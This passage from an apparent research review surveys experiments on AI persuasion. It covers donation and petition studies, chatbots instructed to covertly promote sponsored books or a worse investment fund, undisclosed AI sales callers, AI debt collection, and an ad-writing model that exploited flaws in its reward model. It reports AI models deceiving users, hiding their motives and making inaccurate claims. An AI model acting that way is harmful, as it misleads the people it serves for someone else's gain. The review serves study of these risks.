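These gains tended to come with lower accuracy. Automated fact-checking, which agreed well with professional fact-checkers on a sample, rated 81% of the models' 466,769 claims as accurate. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to supply facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive combination, 30% of claims were inaccurate.

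The false claims don't seem to be why the models were persuasive. In one condition, Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to use made-up information. It made inaccurate claims slightly more often and was no more persuasive. It seems more likely that a model pushed to produce more facts runs out of accurate ones and fills the gap with errors.

The experiments with debaters and canvassers also found that inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and were just as likely to leave people feeling that they had learned a lot. Participants rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up", but these ratings were almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). People are generally poor at spotting lies, and here they also had little time, since a conversation with 37 claims in 14 minutes contains a new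 one about every 23 seconds.

*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion from manipulation by whether people receive reasons they can inspect and reject. The chatbots gave reasons, and participants could have looked up any of them later, but nobody could have inspected more than a few during the conversation. Tarsney's definition of deception ignores intent, so any false claim that shifted someone's opinion was deceptive under it, even though the researchers had asked only for facts.

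A persuader in this position gains nothing by replacing a good true argument with a false one, but listeners don't penalize it for adding false arguments when it runs out of true ones. Since their scepticism doesn't keep it honest, its accuracy depends on the people who train and instruct it. In the contest with experts, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate.

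### Twenty-one pence against seven

The fourth experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* measured behaviour through charitable donations. Eighteen canvassers from the firm AppcoUK competed with Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to describe concretely what a donation would achieve. AppcoUK had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. After a conversation of about ten minutes, each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity.

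People who talked with a canvasser gave an average of 6.6p more of their £1 bonus than people who had chatted about something unrelated, and those who talked with Claude gave 21.3p more. Claude's lead over the canvassers was 14.7p, with a 95% interval of 11.3p to 18.1p.

Claude's effect was therefore about 3.2 times as large as the canvassers', but this ratio is much less certain than Claude's lead. The canvassers' effect could plausibly be as low as 1.5p or as high as 11.6p, and if it was near the top of that range, Claude would have raised less than twice as much as they did. Claude increased the share of people who gave anything by 6 percentage points more than the canvassers did. But most of its advantage seems to have come from larger gifts, since the average donor who had talked with Claude gave about 13p more.

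Linch objects that the result overstates the AI's achievement, because people were deciding about fractions of a pound, and such decisions may not resemble ordinary donations. AppcoUK's donors had given an average of about £36.50 each. The participants were also giving away a bonus they had just received, which is easier than giving from their own savings. The comparison between Claude and the canvassers is fair, because both faced the same low stakes. But it doesn't show which would be more persuasive with larger sums, because the canvassers' skill may be mainly in overcoming a reluctance that people don't feel when giving away a free pound.

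The researchers paid the canvassers £140 an hour, so a ten-minute conversation cost about £23 and raised 6.6p. The experiment was never meant to make money, but these figures show how little it resembled a normal working day at a fundraising firm.

### Changing minds and getting signatures

Success at changing opinions may also be a poor guide to success at changing behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which chatbots asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons, tree protection and the treatment of pigs. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate page and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. In two experiments, the chatbots raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage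 points.

In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared instructions for eight persuasion strategies. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best at increasing support for a petition but the worst at getting people to sign it, with an effect of 16.2 points. Letting the model mix all the other strategies had the largest effect on signing, at 23.7 points, followed by helping people plan exactly when and how they would act, at 21.2.

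Part of the reason may be that the two effects occurred in different people. Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition beforehand, while signatures came mostly from people who already supported it and needed only prompting. Converting opponents is therefore a different task from getting supporters to act, and fundraisers often need to do the second.

Across the eight strategies in the second experiment, the correlation between the effect on opinion and the effect on signing was 0.18. In the first experiment it was 0.05. These figures compare versions of the chatbot with one another, so they don't mean that opinions and actions are unrelated in general, and on average the chatbots changed both. With only eight strategies, a correlation of 0.18 is also compatible with anything from a fairly strong negative relationship to a strong positive one. The finding is still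 a good reason not to treat the AI's 13-point effect on opinions as a forecast of what people will do.

In the donation experiment, the researchers gave Claude instructions about the results of each gift, which had done well at changing behaviour, rather than the instructions that had worked best on opinions. Claim density explains much of the AI's lead in changing opinions, but it may not explain why Claude raised more money. Participants rated Claude above the canvassers on all seven techniques they were asked about, including the use of emotion and of facts. The largest difference was in helping people make a specific plan to give. These ratings are weak evidence about which technique worked, because people who have just given more money may rate everything about their partner more highly.

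In the petition experiments, every persuading model had instructions not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. The published results cover opinions and actions, so they don't show how well the models hid this. Being offered a petition to sign straight after a conversation in favour of it would be a fairly strong hint of the model's aim.

### Five to ten months later

In September 2026 the researchers invited everyone from the debater and canvasser experiments to a follow-up survey. Five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 people from the opinion experiments rated the same policy positions again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points.

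About four and a half months after the original conversation, participants received another £1 and could again give some of it to Save the Children. By then, neither Claude nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on donations. Participants who had talked with Claude gave 1.4p more than those who had talked with a canvasser, but the 95% interval ran from 2.2p less to 5.0p more.

The surviving effect on opinion is small, but it suggests that participants weren't only telling the researchers what they seemed to want to hear. If they had been, the difference should have vanished completely. The AI's quick stream of claims doesn't seem to have changed minds especially shallowly either, because the AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the human persuaders did.

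Studies with shorter follow-ups had found more persistent effects. In the "levers" experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. Linch describes a study in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the reduction lasted at least two months. The Miami canvassers' effect also lasted at least three months, so a single conversation can sometimes have a lasting influence. Different subjects and methods could explain much of the contrast with the new results, but most of the effect of an ordinary policy conversation with an AI seems to disappear within a year.

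How much this matters depends on what the persuader wants. Someone who needs a guard to open a door, or a customer to pay today, doesn't need that person to stay persuaded, but someone who needs allies for a long project would have to keep talking to them. A chatbot can do that cheaply, but nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or weaken as people get used to them.

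### Persuaders and listeners outside the experiments

All of these contests took place in writing, the medium that suits language models best. Face-to-face persuaders can also use their voice, appearance and standing, and can notice when someone is losing interest. Hackenburg's team points to studies in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text, and in which high-quality listening did not make a video conversation more persuasive. Those results make it less likely that the outcome would reverse dramatically in speech, but they are no substitute for testing canvassers at real front doors.

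The listeners were paid volunteers, and many had several conversations. The AI was already ahead in the listeners' first sessions, and it led in 45 of the 49 subgroups the researchers examined. People who would never join such a survey may still respond differently, and outside a survey, a persuader first has to get someone to read and reply for 14 minutes.

The persuaders and listeners were also strangers, so the AI's lead may not hold against a persuader whom the listener already knows and trusts, such as a friend, doctor or colleague. Text messages from friends, for instance, can be unusually effective. A chatbot could eventually gain a similar advantage with someone who has used it every day for a year.

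Finally, the human side included no experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians. Debaters train to win over judges with arguments, and the canvassers were raising money for a single cause. A good salesperson may ask questions, work out what worries the customer, and choose the right moment to close the deal, often over several meetings. These comparisons don't show whether a chatbot can match that, or whether it can do so while hiding that someone is paying for the sales pitch.

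## Chatbots that sell books and funds while hiding why

Two experiments from 2026 gave chatbots roughly the task of a seller with a secret commission, who has to change what customers buy without making them suspicious. One had a chatbot sell electronic books and also measured whether people noticed the steering. The other had a chatbot recommend investment funds and compared it with human advisers on commission.

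### One sponsored book in five

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495. Some used an ordinary search page, while others told a chatbot what they liked and it showed them five matching books at a time. The chatbot ran on one of five leading models, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2.

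In every version, software picked a fifth of the displayed books at random and treated them as sponsored. Someone who ignored all promotion would therefore choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time. On average, the sponsored books also matched the request as well as the others did.

The search page put two sponsored books at the top of each page of ten. A plain chatbot put the sponsored book first but showed the catalogue's description of every book. In the promoting version, the chatbot wrote the descriptions itself and was instructed to push the sponsored book strongly and never reveal that it was doing so. An open version warned people that the chatbot would promote some books, and labelled those books "Sponsored". A subtle version was also instructed to avoid raising suspicion and to keep all the descriptions about the same length.

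| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Reported bias | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Plain chatbot | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Promoting chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Promoting chatbot, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Promoting chatbot, told to be subtle | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

Salvi and his co-authors emphasise that the promoting chatbot had nearly triple the search page's rate. But the search page's 22.4% is so close to 20% that the difference could be chance, so putting books at the top of the page hardly promoted them. The plain chatbot is a better comparison because it used the same screen and the same order. Promotion raised the share choosing a sponsored book by 34 percentage points over the plain chatbot, which means that nearly half of the people who would otherwise have chosen a different book switched to a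 sponsored one. The five models did about equally well.

The chatbots rarely told outright lies about the books. Claims that contradicted the catalogue, such as an inflated rating, were only about 3 percentage points more common for sponsored books than for the others. Plausible claims that nobody could check against the catalogue, such as unsupported praise from critics, were 43 points more common for sponsored books. The chatbots were also 65 points more likely to connect a sponsored book to the reader's stated tastes.

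The chatbots also talked down the alternatives, adding warnings or describing them briefly and flatly. Salvi and colleagues found that sales were more closely associated with this than with anything the chatbots did to make the sponsored book attractive. The association may not be causal, because the chatbots chose their own tactics and may have chosen different ones for customers who were already easy to persuade. But it suggests that selling a book differs from arguing about policy, where chatbots did best by supplying large numbers of facts. The descriptions of sponsored books were also less analytical than those of the other books.

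The sponsored share was 5.7 points lower with labels and a warning, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval, adjusted for multiple comparisons, ran from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 4, so labels may still help somewhat. The researchers ran the open and subtle versions in February, two weeks after the other three, so small differences between the two sets could reflect who signed up.

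### What "detection" measured

After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then named the books the system seemed to favour. Their detection score was the share of those books that were actually sponsored, and everyone who said no scored zero. The subtle chatbot's 9.5% is therefore an average score, not quite the share of people who detected the bias. About 15% of the participants who used it reported bias, and about two thirds of the books they named were sponsored.

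Some people report bias even when there is little to notice. On the search page, 12% of people reported bias, but only 24% of the books they named were sponsored, which is close to what guessing would produce. The subtle chatbot's customers reported bias slightly more often than the plain chatbot's did, though the difference could be chance. But they were much better at naming the sponsored books, so a few of them had evidently noticed something.

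"Bias" was also an awkward word for what the researchers wanted to measure. In the open version, 60% of people said they had noticed none, although they had been warned and shown the labels. Some may have overlooked the labels, but others probably knew the books were sponsored and still thought the recommendations were fair. If so, some people in the other versions may also have recognised a sales pitch and answered no. The detection scores are best read as the share of people who noticed the steering and objected to it enough to call it bias.

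### Skill at hiding, or nobody looking

The promoting chatbot's steering seems to have gone unnoticed mainly because customers weren't looking for it. Its instructions encouraged it to be explicit, and it used superlatives or emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for the others. Its descriptions of sponsored books were also 67 words longer on average. Even so, 78% of its customers reported no bias. About 80% of the books named by customers who did report bias were sponsored, so identifying the favoured book was fairly easy for anyone who suspected there was one.

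The subtle version is a better test of skill, but its results are not very impressive. The promoting chatbot scored 34.4 points higher than the plain one on sales and 14.3 points higher on detection. The subtle chatbot's leads were 13.8 and 5.9 points, both about 60% smaller, though these proportions are rough because few people reported bias in either version. A chatbot that was good at concealment should have become harder to detect without losing as many sales, but this one seems to have become harder to detect mainly by pushing less. It also followed its instructions imperfectly, since its descriptions of sponsored books were still 29 words longer than the others.

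A company may not need that talent. The subtle chatbot still changed the choices of about 14 in 100 people, and its customers were hardly more likely to report bias than the plain chatbot's. If millions of people shop with a chatbot and few suspect bias, quiet promotion could be very profitable.

The experiment can't show how often people would detect the hidden motive if they were suspicious. Researchers could test this by warning people that the chatbot might have a hidden favourite, leaving out the labels and paying for correct guesses. People in lie-detection studies are right about 54% of the time, but they are usually told to look for lies. The book buyers weren't, so their low scores don't show that chatbots hide a motive better than people do. The study also took about 11 minutes, and Salvi and colleagues expect people to detect more as they get used to commercial chatbots.

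### Brand names in ordinary answers

Unlike people shopping for a book, the participants in *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) had no particular reason to think about products. The researchers asked 179 Americans to use a chatbot for everyday tasks such as planning meals or writing a cover letter, and told them that the study was about the chatbot's personality. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5.

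A third of the participants used a normal chatbot. The other two thirds used one that inferred their interests from the conversation and worked relevant products into its answers, nearly eight times per conversation on average. For half of these people, a small "Sponsored" link appeared beneath each answer that contained an advertisement.

In each advertising group, between 67% and 88% of people noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant felt that the chatbot was "just giving suggestions". About half of the people shown the "Sponsored" link said they hadn't noticed it, and hardly anyone clicked it. Some people with more experience of chatbots recognised the advertisements immediately, because the chatbots they knew didn't advertise.

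Users can therefore notice a product without noticing that someone paid for it to appear. People often mention brands without being paid, and so do chatbots, because brands are common in the text they learn from. A chatbot's recommendation of a calorie-counting app may look the same whether or not the app's maker is paying. As with the shop assistant's secret commission, checking the advice wouldn't reveal the payment, so hiding it takes almost no skill.

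The unlabelled GPT-4o version received the highest ratings for credibility and helpfulness, and the labels made people less trusting. But each combination of model and version had only about 30 users, so differences in their ratings are uncertain. *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026), a later account for general readers, reports that the advertisements influenced people's choices about products. The evidence for this is weaker than in the book experiment because it comes largely from participants' own reports, and from 27 people who asked the chatbot about a product it had advertised, rather than from purchases.

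### Low stakes and control of the shelf

The book buyers probably didn't mind much which of five similar books they got, and that would make them easy to steer. After choosing, they could keep their book or take $1 instead, and about two thirds took the dollar, although books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average. In a pilot that offered $2, almost everyone took the money.

The promoting chatbot's customers don't seem to have ended up with books they wanted less. About 38% of them kept their book, compared with 30% of the plain chatbot's customers, though the difference could be due to chance. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone decide again. Of the roughly 152 people who had kept a book after talking to the promoting chatbot, 26 now took the dollar instead, as did 10 of the roughly 133 who had kept one after using the search page. Most people evidently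 didn't mind the steering enough to change their decision, though some resented it.

In another experiment, which Zac and Gal describe in the online publication ProMarket, 265 people were each given €15 to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and could keep whatever they didn't spend. They used ordinary search, ChatGPT, Gemini or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive items. People who used a chatbot spent more than those who searched, and the instructed version raised spending the most, by over a euro on average. The clothes had no better customer ratings, though ratings are only a rough guide to quality.

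People in this experiment trusted the chatbots less than ordinary search and found the task harder with them, but still spent more. Zac and Gal report that the participants did not detect the steering. A neutral language model could identify manipulative wording in the conversations with moderate accuracy. Someone who checks many conversations may therefore notice a sales pitch that one shopper misses, particularly if the same company's products keep getting the warmest descriptions.

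People spent more partly because they saw different products. Amazon's search tends to favour best-sellers, while the chatbots drew attention to well-known brands, which often cost more. ChatGPT and Gemini did this without instructions to raise spending, so higher spending alone doesn't show that a chatbot is good at selling.

The book chatbots had less control over the choice of products, because software returned the five books and the chatbot had to show them all. But a chatbot promoting a book also wrote the descriptions of its competitors, and the researchers asked participants not to look up the books elsewhere. The laptop assistant's customer, by contrast, can read the specifications on the box or check reviews on his phone. The 34-point effect therefore reflects both persuasive wording and control over nearly everything the customer reads. Many people may shop this way if they rely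 on one assistant, but an equally skilled chatbot would probably sell less to someone who consults other sources.

### Persuading people to choose a worse fund

Because the sponsored books were a random selection, the experiment can't show whether a chatbot could sell people something clearly worse. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested this with two invented funds that followed the same imaginary stock index. Each investor received 100 units of experimental money in each of six rounds, and decided at the start how much of it (x) to invest every time. The final value of the investment was

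(x − purchase fee) × (1 − management fee) × growth.

One fund charged 2 units per purchase and a 9% management fee, and the other charged 6 units and 3%. For someone investing 45 units a round, the first fund leaves 43 × 0.91 = 39.1 before growth, and the second leaves 39 × 0.97 = 37.8. For someone investing all 100, the second is better, leaving 91.2 compared with 89.2 in the first. The two are equal at about 67 units. Both funds grow at the same rate, so the index's performance doesn't change which fund is better for a given investor.

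Each fund had one low fee and one high fee, so it was not obvious which was worse. Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. Other investors could exchange up to ten messages with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. The researchers gave the chatbot the amount to be invested, both funds' fees and a randomly chosen fund to promote, but no sales tactics.

| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
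|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, no interest disclosed | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot from a "bank" with a disclosed interest | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Ordinary people on commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Self-described financial advisers on commission | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Compared with no advice, the chatbot raised the share of people who chose correctly by 23.6 percentage points when it had instructions to promote the better fund, and lowered it by 29.3 points when it had instructions to promote the worse one. If it were equally likely to promote either fund, about 61% of its users would choose correctly, slightly fewer than without advice.

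Among investors who put in 67 units or more, 88% chose the better fund without advice, but only 48% did so after a chatbot promoted the worse one. Many of them may have been following a rule of choosing the fund with the lower management fee. That rule works for large amounts but not for small ones, where only 28% of unadvised investors chose correctly. People who rely on such a rule may find it hard to defend a correct choice against a fluent argument about fees.

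Disclosing the bank's interest made no detectable difference. Another participant played the bank, and the investors knew that this person's bonus depended on their choice, but not the size of the bonus or which fund would earn it. A suspicious investor could have guessed the fund from the chatbot's recommendation, but few seem to have discounted the advice. Given the margins of error, the disclosure could still have reduced the chatbot's influence by a few points.

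The experiment was a better test of whether the adviser could steer investors than of whether it could hide its motive. Greubel and his co-authors didn't report asking investors which fund they thought the adviser wanted to sell, so it's unclear how many guessed correctly and followed the advice anyway.

The stakes were again low. At the index's average growth, choosing the worse fund cost someone who invested everything about 6p, and it never cost anyone more than about 9p. Few people would spend long checking fees to save so little. Real investors have more reason to check, but Greubel and colleagues cite earlier research showing that real investors also buy funds with needlessly high fees. Larger sums might make people more careful, but apparently not enough to reliably avoid such mistakes.

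### Human advisers on commission

The book experiment had no human seller, so it can't show whether an experienced bookseller would have done better than the chatbot. The fund experiment did include human advisers, who earned £2.50 if the investor chose the fund they were promoting, far more than the investor stood to lose. Investors knew the adviser's bonus depended on their choice, so the bank's chatbot is the closest comparison.

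That chatbot outperformed ordinary people acting as advisers by 9.9 points when promoting the better fund and by 13.6 when promoting the worse one. The share of participants who chose the better fund was 55 points higher when the chatbot promoted it than when the chatbot promoted the worse one, compared with a 31-point difference for the human advisers. The researchers ran the groups on different days, and the participants differed somewhat, but adjusting for their characteristics barely changed the results.

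Faster arithmetic probably explains part of the chatbot's lead. In a separate check, GPT-5 mini identified the better fund 99% of the time, while more than a third of unadvised investors could not. A human adviser who doesn't understand the fees will struggle to make a convincing case even for the better fund. But a correct calculation weakens the case for the worse fund, and the chatbot's lead was larger when it was selling that fund. So it must also have been better at making a misleading case, or investors must have trusted its answers more because they came from an AI.

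The researchers found no clear explanation for the chatbot's lead. Investors sent about as many messages to people as to the chatbot, usually only one. The chatbot wrote more and discussed fees more often, in 91% of conversations compared with 81% for people, but differences in the types of argument explained little of its lead. GPT-5 mini rated the chatbot's conversations as more persuasive than the human ones, 6.2 to 4.7 on a nine-point scale. This is weak evidence because the same model had written the chatbot's advice and might rate its own style more highly. A second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, produced similar results, so such bias is less likely to be the whole explanation for the higher ratings.

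The comparison with professionals is closer. Greubel and colleagues recruited 200 people who described themselves as financial advisers and paired each with an investor. When the advisers promoted the worse fund, 38.4% of investors still chose the better one, compared with 34.8% for the two chatbot versions combined. When the advisers promoted the better fund, the share of investors who chose it was about 6 points lower than with the chatbots. Changing which fund was promoted therefore shifted the share choosing the better fund by 44 points for the advisers and 54 for the chatbots. With about 100 investors steered toward each fund, the margin of error on that 10-point difference is roughly 13 points, so the advisers and chatbots could be equally persuasive.

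Professional experience may therefore matter more here than it did for canvassers. The professionals were better than ordinary people at selling the worse fund, though the evidence is also weak. They worked in writing, for a small bonus, and with strangers, so they had none of the advantages of knowing a client. But an adviser who hopes to keep a client for years has a reason not to recommend the worse fund.

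## AI callers, sales agents and advertisements in working companies

The investors in the fund experiment dealt with an adviser once, but a company usually wants more than one decision from a customer. When the laptop shop puts a sign in its window, it first wants attention, meaning that people stop and read. It then wants a purchase, and after that lasting value, from a customer who keeps the laptop, pays his instalments and comes back for the next one. A sales method can help with one of these and harm another. For example, a misleading sign might bring many people into the shop who then leave annoyed.

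In tests on real customers, AI has matched human work at getting attention and good salespeople at getting purchases, although in the best-known sales experiment the customers didn't know a machine was calling. The most detailed evidence on lasting value comes from debt collection, where AI callers did worse than people and part of the damage remained a year later.

### Pictures that people click

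Online advertisers usually measure attention by the click-through rate, the number of clicks per appearance of an advertisement. INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* describes how Remi Daviet and Yohei Nishimura compared AI-made images with a professional designer's in an Instagram campaign for an outdoor-activities company. The AI images had an average click-through rate of 0.98% and the designer's had 0.65%, with standard deviations of 0.26 and 0.31 percentage points. If these deviations describe individual images and the rates follow a bell curve, a random image by the designer would have a higher rate than a random AI image about one time in five.

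In this campaign, marketers checked the AI's images against the brand's standards, and the researchers' software searched for the ones likely to perform well. The result therefore compares one designer with a team of marketers who had an AI tool. Most companies would probably use AI this way.

A much larger study used advertisements on Taboola, a company that places them on publishers' websites. According to MediaPost, the researchers matched "sibling" advertisements, one made by AI and one by people, from the same advertiser, campaign and day. In the raw data, the AI advertisements had a click-through rate of 0.76%, compared with 0.65% for the human-made ones, but the two performed about equally under the strictest statistical controls. The matched comparison covered 4,633 advertisements by 202 brands during one month of 2023, according to MediaCat's *Disguised AI ads outperform human ones*,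 so the AI images came from an early generator.

BestMediaInfo's *AI-generated ads deliver human-level CTR in live campaigns* reports no loss in conversions, the purchases or other actions that an advertiser hopes will follow a click. The researchers came from four universities, but AdNews' *Study* (2026) says that Taboola commissioned the work, and the AI images came from Taboola's own tool.

AI images that people took for human work got more clicks than human-made images or AI images that looked artificial. They may have done better because they were better pictures, rather than because people thought a human had made them. To find out, researchers would have to show the same image with and without an AI label. According to the Technical University of Munich, people couldn't reliably tell which images AI had made, so advertisers may gain the advantage without trying to hide their use of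 AI.

### How Meta trained a writer on clicks

Meta offers advertisers a tool that rewrites their text in several versions, and they choose which to run. The tool's first language model imitated examples of good advertisements. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes its replacement, AdLlama, which learned from what people had clicked. The idea goes back at least to 2019, when Hughes and colleagues trained a model to write advertisements that maximise predicted clicks, according to the survey *Natural Language Generation for Advertising* (2023). Meta had far more data than most researchers, and it could test the result on its own customers.

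The training worked in four steps:

1. Advertisers wrote several texts for one advertisement, and Facebook showed them with the same image and the same target audience.
2. Facebook recorded the clicks. The researchers kept texts that had appeared at least 2,000 times, sorted them into about 7 million pairs, and marked the text with the higher click-through rate in each pair as the better one.
3. They fitted a reward model, a program that gives any text a score, so that differences in score predicted which text in a pair had won.
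4. The writer, a small Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, produced new texts. The reward model scored them, and a training algorithm adjusted the writer so that it would produce high-scoring texts more often.

In the third step, if texts A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the model's estimate of the chance that A gets the higher click-through rate is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

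Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a lead of 0.3 gives about 57%. In the fourth step, the algorithm adjusts the writer to maximise the average of

r − β · D_KL − α · length.

D_KL measures how far the writer has moved from its starting model, much as Cicero's planner measured its distance from human play. The last term penalizes long texts. The constants β and α set the weight of each penalty.

These penalties didn't stop the writer from exploiting mistakes in the reward model. When training went on too long, the scores kept rising while the texts became repetitive or irrelevant. The researchers therefore used a second reward model and a small number of human judges to help choose an earlier version of the writer.

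The reward model picked the winner in only about 57% of pairs it hadn't seen before, partly because click counts are noisy. Suppose people truly click one text 3.0% of the time and another 3.2%, and Facebook shows each 2,000 times. The worse text will get more clicks by luck in about a third of such pairs, so even a perfect model would often appear wrong. A weak model can still be useful if its small advantage applies to hundreds of thousands of advertisements.

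Jiang and colleagues tested AdLlama for ten weeks in early 2024 on 34,849 American advertisers. About half received AdLlama, and the rest received a model that only imitated good examples. AdLlama's users had a click-through rate of about 3.3%, compared with about 3.1% for the other group, a relative increase of 6.7%. The standard error implies a 95% interval from about 0.7% to 13% for that increase, so the gain could be very small or about twice the estimate.

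Better wording may not explain all of AdLlama's advantage. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their advertisements, and Facebook's delivery system shows the best-performing versions more often. An advertiser who enters more versions is more likely to have a good one, even if the average version is no better. The study also compared AdLlama with an older AI writer, so it doesn't show whether AdLlama writes better than a human copywriter.

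This process didn't require a theory of why people click. The reward model can't distinguish a text that explains a product clearly from one that plays on a reader's worries, so if both get the same clicks, the writing model learns to produce both. Facebook users' reactions to millions of human-written texts served as practice for the model, which answers part of the sceptics' argument that language models read about people but never practise on them.

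AdLlama had only one round of this training, though, and it used old records, not people's responses to the model's own texts. Jiang and colleagues suggest adding those responses in further rounds, so that the model could try styles no advertiser had used and keep the ones that worked. It would then learn by experiment, as a salesperson does, but from far more people than any salesperson meets.

An AI that writes advertisements and learns from clicks is learning to get attention, so it may become good at attracting people who look and leave without buying. Meta's researchers say that purchases are the real goal, but they are so rare that the data are too noisy to train on easily. The AI also writes for an audience rather than for each person. This fits the view of Jake Teeny, a marketing professor quoted in Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), that AI is currently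 more useful for choosing who sees an advertisement than for adapting the message to each person.

### Sales calls from an undisclosed machine

The best-known comparison of sales by AI and human callers predates modern chatbots. *Machines versus Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) describes a field experiment in which a company phoned more than 6,200 customers to offer them a loan renewal. Chatbots that didn't disclose they were bots sold as well as proficient workers and about four times as well as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot said it was a bot before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%.

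Suppose proficient workers sell to 20 of every 100 customers. The undisclosed chatbot would also sell to 20, and an inexperienced worker to 5. Adding one sentence at the start of the call to disclose the chatbot would reduce its sales to about 4.

Customers rated the same chatbot as less knowledgeable and less empathetic when it disclosed that it was a chatbot. Luo and colleagues attribute this to a prejudice against machines. The effect was weaker among customers who had used AI before, and when the chatbot disclosed its identity later. Late disclosure may suit the seller, but it means customers hear the sales pitch before learning a fact that would have put many people off. Everyone could tell that the caller was selling a loan, so the chatbot hid only its identity.

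The calls in this experiment were highly structured, the offer was attractive, and customers decided within about a minute, so the result doesn't show that a machine can sell anything to anyone. A caller who only has to clearly present a good offer has little need to judge what worries the customer or when to stop talking. The result fits the weak version of the claim about AI influence, because the chatbot only had to be competent at a routine job, and a company can run many copies of it.

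The penalty for disclosure may also have changed since 2019. Far more people have now used AI, which should reduce the penalty if Luo and colleagues are right that experience with AI softens it. In the online debates with GPT-4, people moved further towards their opponent's view when they thought the opponent was an AI. But the debates are a poor guide to how customers would now respond to a sales call, because people in a debate don't have to commit to anything like a loan.

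More recent chatbots can handle less structured conversations. In a 2025 field experiment, Fang and colleagues studied a chatbot that answered shoppers' questions before they bought something on a large retail platform. It raised sales by 16.3% compared with no service, and returns didn't rise or product ratings fall, according to Tannenbaum's (2026) summary in *Selling in the Wild*. The result on returns is encouraging, because pushy selling should lead people to regret purchases and return them. But no service is easy to beat, and the comparison doesn't show how the chatbot would do against a good assistant.

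Tannenbaum's paper compares a language model with human sales staff on 20 websites with live chat. Of the visitors who chatted with Javo, the AI agent, 11.26% went on to buy, book or become a sales lead, compared with 11.20% of those who chatted with a person. Javo told visitors in its greeting that it was an AI. If the result is right, disclosure no longer prevents a chatbot from selling as well as ordinary staff.

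There are good reasons not to rely on this paper yet. Its only author, Tannenbaum, works for the company that makes Javo. The websites assigned visitors at random, but the comparison includes only those who started a conversation, and people willing to chat with a machine may differ from those who want a person. The revenue measure is also supposed to subtract refunds made up to 30 days after the end of September, but the paper appeared in early October 2026, before that period had ended.

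### Calling people who are late with a payment

Collecting a debt is harder than offering an attractive loan, because the caller asks for money and gives nothing new in return. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied debt collection at a large online lender in China that used both human and AI callers. Most of the borrowers were young, and many of the debts were small.

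The AI callers followed a script and were not language models. They sorted the borrower's replies into seven categories and spoke in a voice that people could easily recognise as synthetic. They told borrowers how much they owed, asked for payment within two hours, and listed what would happen if they didn't pay. If a borrower was short of money, the AI might suggest borrowing from family or friends.

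In one experiment, the lender randomly selected a tenth of its larger cases, all borrowers who had fallen behind for the second time. Human callers handled half of these cases from the second day after the missed payment. AI callers handled the other half from the second day to the fifth, and people took over on the sixth. For smaller debts, Choi and colleagues compared borrowers on either side of a company cutoff. AI callers almost always kept cases of 300 yuan (about $42) or less, while people took over slightly larger ones by the sixth day. Borrowers who owed 295 yuan are probably very similar to those who owed 305, so a sudden difference in repayment at 300 should come from the callers.

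The table shows how much less the AI side had collected, as a share of the original late payment and with a discount for money that arrived later.

| Time since the missed payment | AI for four days, then people (larger debts) | AI throughout (small debts) |
|---|---|---|
| Day 2 | 9 points less | 4 points less |
| Day 30 | 0.8 points less | 9 points less |
| Day 360 | 0.7 points less | 5 points less |

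In the randomized experiment, the gap grew to 12 points by the fifth day, then fell to 2 points by the tenth, after people had taken over. The early figure for small debts understates the human advantage, because AI callers also handled about 80% of the cases just above the 300-yuan limit for the first two days of calls.

The gap for small debts narrowed after the first month partly because human callers gradually gave up on old debts, while the AI kept phoning almost twice a day for a year. Such persistence is one of the advantages in the weak version of the claim, but here it closed only part of the gap. The remaining difference was largest among borrowers with poor credit scores. This may be because people with good scores needed only a reminder, which a machine can give, while the others needed persuading.

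### Promises made to a machine

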